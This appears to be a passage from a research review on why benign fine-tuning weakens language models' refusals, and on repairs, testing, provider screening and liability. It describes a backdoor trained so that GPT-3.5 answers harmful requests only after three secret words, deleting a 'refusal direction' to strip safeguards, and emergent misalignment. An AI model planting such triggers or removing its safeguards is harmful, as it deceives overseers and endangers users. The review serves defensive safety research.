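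Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute that fine-tuning must make a model less safe. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of training steps, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. This matches the earlier evidence that aggressive settings made the damage worse and that versions tuned for task accuracy often ended up nearly as safe as they began. Training settings explain much about how much fine-tuning changes a model, but less about why the change weakens refusals more than other skills, and they can't explain the gap between 13.0% and 76.2%.

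### Does the model still recognise harm?

Guo and colleagues favour another explanation, in which a fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful but no longer refuses it as a result. A model processes text through a series of layers, each passing numbers called activations to the next. The researchers converted the activations after each layer into scores for possible first words of the answer. They tested a Llama-3.1 model, whose safety training included about 10,000 extra refusals, before and after fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

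They then gave both versions the same harmful requests and copied the final layer's activations from the original into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin. The margin is the score of the strongest refusal word minus that of the strongest compliant word. In the two-option example, where the margin fell from 2 to −1, restoring that share of the loss would raise it to about 1.9.

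The 96.9% result is weaker evidence than it seems that part of the old response survives. The final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore the refusal whatever had gone wrong in earlier layers. The refusal scores in the middle layers are better evidence.

Guo and colleagues also found that starting this model's answers with "I'm sorry" cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights. They take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of safety is intact. But a refusal phrase had almost the same effect on the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training. The ease of repair supports their account better, since ten safety examples were enough to bring refusals back. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning largely preserves the way the loss on harmful text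 varies around a model's weights, which similarly suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it.

Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. After training on the 100 examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They interpret the rise as a refusal mechanism becoming fragile, but some of it may have occurred because the model was refusing less often. The measure uses the squared gradient of the log-probability of refusing, which grows as refusals become less likely. In the two-option example, this quantity corresponds to (1 − *P*)², where *P* is the chance of refusal. It rises from 0.014 to 0.53 as *P* falls from 88% to 27%, an increase of nearly 40-fold with no change in the mechanism. This effect would not explain why sensitivity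 rose only in the last layers, so the location of the rise is more informative than its size.

All these results come from two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. For the extra safety training, Guo and colleagues mostly trained the models to imitate refusals. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but fine-tuning that model on 100 Alpaca examples still raised its attack success rate from 0% to 67.0%. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which might produce refusals that are harder or easier to remove.

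### Correcting needless refusals

A developer can also weaken refusals while trying to fix over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. To correct this, the developer might train the model on such requests paired with helpful answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that models that learned to answer harmless requests they had wrongly refused also became more willing to answer harmful ones.

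In the two-option example, training reduces the lead of "refuse" on harmless requests, and its lead on harmful requests shrinks too. The effect was small when the model could learn a narrow exception and large when it had to become less inclined to refuse in general. Wang, Hu and colleagues designed their data to provoke this effect, and ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in their tests. Their finding is therefore a warning for anyone correcting over-refusal, but it may not explain the losses after training on Alpaca, because a model would refuse few of its requests even before training.

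### Emergent misalignment

Losing refusals is different from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area, as with Askin and colleagues' misaligned teacher, makes it behave badly in many others. That training data is itself faulty, whereas benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals with harmless data. A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when someone asks for it, but a misaligned model may give a bad answer to an innocent question.

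Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment appears on some questions more than others. A model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training partly predicted its later alignment scores, so some of the unevenness comes from the original model. The training also changed activations on the training and test questions in similar ways, which may help explain how a narrow fault spreads. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, better settings prevented much of the loss of refusals. A developer who checks only whether a fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment, because the questions that reveal it need not be harmful.

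## What reduces the risk, and who can apply it?

Vetting reused output removes bad examples from the training data, but fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is good. The remedies depend on who controls the weights and the training. A downstream developer can limit how much training changes the model, add safety examples, repair the model afterwards and test it again. A company that hosts fine-tuning for its customers can also screen their data and decline to serve an unsafe model. The original developer of an open-weight model has to act before release, because afterwards anyone can change the weights.

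### Gentler training

The simplest precaution is to change the model less. Kim and colleagues' better settings did this, and LoRA often does too, because it trains only a small added update. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time with LoRA and 75.4% of the time when all the weights were trained. The LoRA version also kept nearly all of its general knowledge.

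The protection weakened with more data. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA version's attack success rate was 44.8%. It had also been through far more training, with about 780 updates compared with fewer than 20 for 100 examples, based on five passes in batches of 32. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 9.1% after the same 5,000 examples, so the model matters as well.

A larger comparison also suggests that LoRA alone is not enough. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for one pass through each harmless dataset. Training on mathematics lowered the average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44 points, and training on programming by 0.3 to 64.5 points, depending on the model.

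### Adding safety examples

A developer can also mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, which has about 50,000 examples. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The small rise between 500 and 1,000 is about eight of the 330 test requests and may be chance. All four rates were well above the original model's 5.5%.

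Guo and colleagues got a much better result by adding the safety examples after fine-tuning. Once fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, further training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The order of training probably explains much of the difference. In the mixed dataset, the 500 safety examples were only about 1% of the data, and the other 99% kept training the model to answer directly. In the repair, the model trained only on refusals, and no later training weakened them. Qi and colleagues' own tests fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned on only ten examples designed to make the model obey every instruction, adding ten safety examples cut the harmfulness rate from 87.3% to 13.0%.

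Qi and colleagues also suggest that their recovery was incomplete because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3.5 safe, and imitating a few refusals may not restore all the effects of that training. Guo and colleagues give the most detail about repairing copies that had already learned extra refusals by imitation, so more examples of the same kind may have worked unusually well.

Neither experiment measured over-refusal, which matters most for the repair. A model that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of 0%. Guo and colleagues checked general abilities after the repair and found mostly small changes, although two of eight repaired copies lost 10.6 and 13.0 points on a yes/no reading test. But these tests have fixed answer options, and the standard software scores them by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option, so a model could do well on them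 and still refuse every open question. Before using this repair, a developer should therefore test it on ordinary requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous.

### Safe LoRA, step by step

Some repairs need no safety examples because they edit the weights directly. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that uses the published base and safety-trained versions of a model and works on one layer at a time.

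1. Subtract the base weights from the safety-trained weights. The difference, *V* = *W*(safety-trained) − *W*(base), stands for what post-training changed.
2. Build the projection matrix *P* = *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ. Multiplying an update by *P* keeps the part that lies in directions *V* covers and removes the rest.
3. Fine-tune with LoRA as usual, which produces an update Δ*W*.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between Δ*W* and *P*Δ*W*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If it falls below a threshold τ, replace Δ*W* with *P*Δ*W*. Otherwise leave the update alone.

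Suppose a layer has only two directions and post-training changed the first one. An update of (1, 4) projects to (1, 0), and the similarity between the two is 1/√17, or about 0.24. With τ at 0.35, a value Hsu and colleagues used, the method keeps (1, 0) and discards the rest. An update of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so the method leaves it unchanged, even though it moves just as far in the second direction.

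In a real layer, *V* can be a square matrix with an inverse. *P* is then the identity matrix, so the exact formula leaves every update unchanged. For their main results, Hsu and colleagues used a faster substitute, *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖, where ‖*V*‖ is the overall size of *V*. The substitute scales each part of the update according to how much post-training changed the weights in that direction, so it is not a true projection.

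The method assumes that *V* represents safety, but post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Seth and colleagues cite Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that safety and capability updates cannot be cleanly separated in this way.

The first results were nevertheless strong. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its average harmfulness score was 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Safe LoRA lowered it to 1.09, close to the 1.06 it scored before fine-tuning, and raised its conversation quality score from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered harmfulness only to 2.04, but Hsu and colleagues had added just ten of them to about 50,000 Alpaca examples. They did not report an Alpaca test for Llama-3-8B, because fine-tuning it at a suitable learning rate had barely weakened its refusals.

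Vishnubhotla and colleagues then tested Safe LoRA on four newer models. The table compares the most accurate version each method produced, since a developer would probably deploy that one.

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA: accuracy, harmful answers | Safe LoRA: accuracy, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science problems | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
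| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science problems | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

On school mathematics, Safe LoRA made Llama safer with almost no loss of accuracy, and made Qwen3-4B safer and more accurate. On the science problems, it made both larger models less accurate and less safe. A developer using Llama could instead choose the safest version of Safe LoRA, which gave 3.3% harmful answers on the science task. That is only slightly better than ordinary LoRA, and accuracy would drop to 67.7%.

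Neither study measured over-refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect over-refusal, but left out its 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

### A patch for models that other people have fine-tuned

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may have neither its training data nor the means to retrain it. Han and Takahashi designed a patch for this situation. They run the official safety-trained model on harmful and harmless prompts and average its activations for each group. In the version they feature most, the difference between the averages gives a direction *v* in each layer, scaled to length 1. The patch then changes each of the chosen weight matrices *W* in that layer by

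Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

The patch strengthens the part of the matrix's output that points along *v*. With λ at 0.2, the setting used for small models, that part becomes 20% stronger. The same patch works on every model fine-tuned from the same official parent, and a company can remove it later.

Han and Takahashi report that the patch recovered about 55% of the average gap between fine-tuned and official models for Llama-3.2-1B, and about 36% for Qwen3-1.7B. The gap is averaged over scores for harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability, so these percentages do not measure safety alone.

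Llama's safety score had fallen by an average of 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by about 8.5, so the patched models scored higher than the official one. Over-refusal and general ability changed little. The Qwen models' main problem was over-refusal rather than lost safety. The patch still raised their safety score above the official model's, but the different ways of calculating *v* involved sharper trade-offs between safety and both over-refusal and general ability. A company should therefore find out what is wrong with a model before choosing a patch that strengthens refusals.

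### Comparing repairs

Most defences are evaluated with different models, tests and judges, so their results are hard to compare. Seth and colleagues built a software library, SafeTune, to test them under one protocol. The table gives average refusal rates on harmful requests for three kinds of repair. Task arithmetic adds a "safety" difference to the finished weights, much like *V* above. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning but alters updates that conflict with safety. Negative preference optimisation trains the finished model away from harmful answers.

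| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | Negative preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

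Task arithmetic takes seconds and may be enough after a mild loss of safety. The other two methods did better after larger losses, but they can take hours, and SafeGrad requires the original fine-tuning data.

Nine of the twelve repaired models refused more often than the original model. Some of this increase may be an improvement, because the tests include jailbreaks that the original sometimes answered. The repaired models may also have become more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones. SafeTune includes a separate test for over-refusal, but Seth and colleagues give no over-refusal rates alongside these results.

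The strength of a repair needs tuning as well. In one case study, training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors lowered its refusal rate on one benchmark from 87.0% to 57.5%. A method that merges weights only in selected layers raised the rate to 72.0% in about four seconds, with no loss of accuracy on medical questions. Task arithmetic at full strength instead lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and cut medical accuracy from about 51% to 20.7%.

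### Testing the model for its actual job

Whatever remedy a developer chooses, the model needs another safety test before deployment, and a general benchmark may miss important faults. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

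A test before fine-tuning would have shown that the original model was already poor at this task. The lending test also seems to have been small, since all of its percentages are multiples of 1/24. The reported fall in refusals from 8.3% to zero may therefore represent only two prompts. The rise in biased answers is better evidence. After a weight repair and an adjustment to the model's activations, 83.3% of answers still showed the bias, even though the refusal rate for general harmful requests had risen to 97.5%.

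A useful test for the customer-support company would include harmful requests in every language its customers use, ordinary support questions, and harmless questions that sound alarming. The company should run this test on the original model and again after every round of retraining.

### What a company that hosts fine-tuning can do

A model provider that fine-tunes models for its customers can screen the data they upload. OpenAI was already doing this in 2023, but Qi and colleagues found that its system flagged none of their 100 openly harmful examples. Better screening was possible, since OpenAI's separate moderation tool flagged 21% of the harmful answers and GPT-4, acting as judge, gave every example the worst score. But even GPT-4 flagged none of the examples that taught the model to obey without using openly harmful wording.

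Screening training data for harmful content cannot prevent the harms caused by benign fine-tuning, because benign data contains no harmful content to find. A provider could instead rank examples by their likely effect on safety, but in Guo and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on even the examples ranked least risky removed many refusals.

The provider can also mix safety examples into every customer's data, control the training settings and test the finished model before serving it. Testing is the most direct check for accidental damage, but a malicious customer can evade it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three secret words. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% in the standard test and 63.3% when the secret words were added.

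Some providers may have improved their safeguards since then, as Fraser and colleagues suspected of OpenAI in 2025.

### What the original developer can do

The developer of an open-weight model cannot inspect later training data or withdraw copies people have already downloaded, but it can estimate before release how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes such a test for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

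The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly compared with other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The main strength of this kind of test is that it estimates how much harm the model could do once its refusals are gone. It does not protect the customer-support company from losing refusals by accident, and it covers only the dangers the developer chose to test. Its estimate could also prove too low if someone later finds a better way to train the model.

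Another approach is to make the safeguards harder to remove. In a comparison by Seth and colleagues, TAR, a method for making open-weight models resistant to tampering, and several other training-time defences barely did better than fine-tuning with no defence, and they failed to carry over between model families. Some methods may work better in the settings their inventors designed them for, but developers should not assume that a defence will work on a new model without testing it.

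People also remove safeguards on purpose, and remedies that rely on the downstream developer's cooperation won't stop someone who wants an unsafe model. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which researchers deleted a "refusal direction" from Qwen chat models, which then complied with up to about 80% of harmful test requests. Their own patch strengthens the same kind of direction, so publishing the patch could help people who want to weaken refusals. Developers also can't easily keep track of modified models. In their November 2026 paper, Han and Takahashi counted about 2,700 published derivatives of just four small base models, though most of the derivatives presumably have ordinary purposes.

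### Who is responsible?

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, a second company accidentally weakens those refusals by fine-tuning it, and the resulting product hurts someone. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that the law was unclear about who would be liable. If the original model would not have caused the harm, fine-tuning may break the causal link to its developer. They argue that a company building a tutoring app for children should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, and should not rely on the earlier safety training. They also suggest that licences for open models could require a safety test before anyone releases a fine-tuned version, though such terms would be hard to enforce.

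In the European Union, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model can take on a model provider's duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 5 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one three-millionth as many. The company would need about a million times as much fine-tuning data to reach the threshold.

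The customer-support company would therefore almost certainly not become a model provider by this measure, although other parts of the Act could still apply to its product. The threshold is also a poor guide to safety. Fine-tuning on Guo and colleagues' 100 Alpaca examples removed most of Llama's refusals. If each example had 200 tokens, five passes through them would total 100,000 tokens, or about one part in 150 million of the original training.
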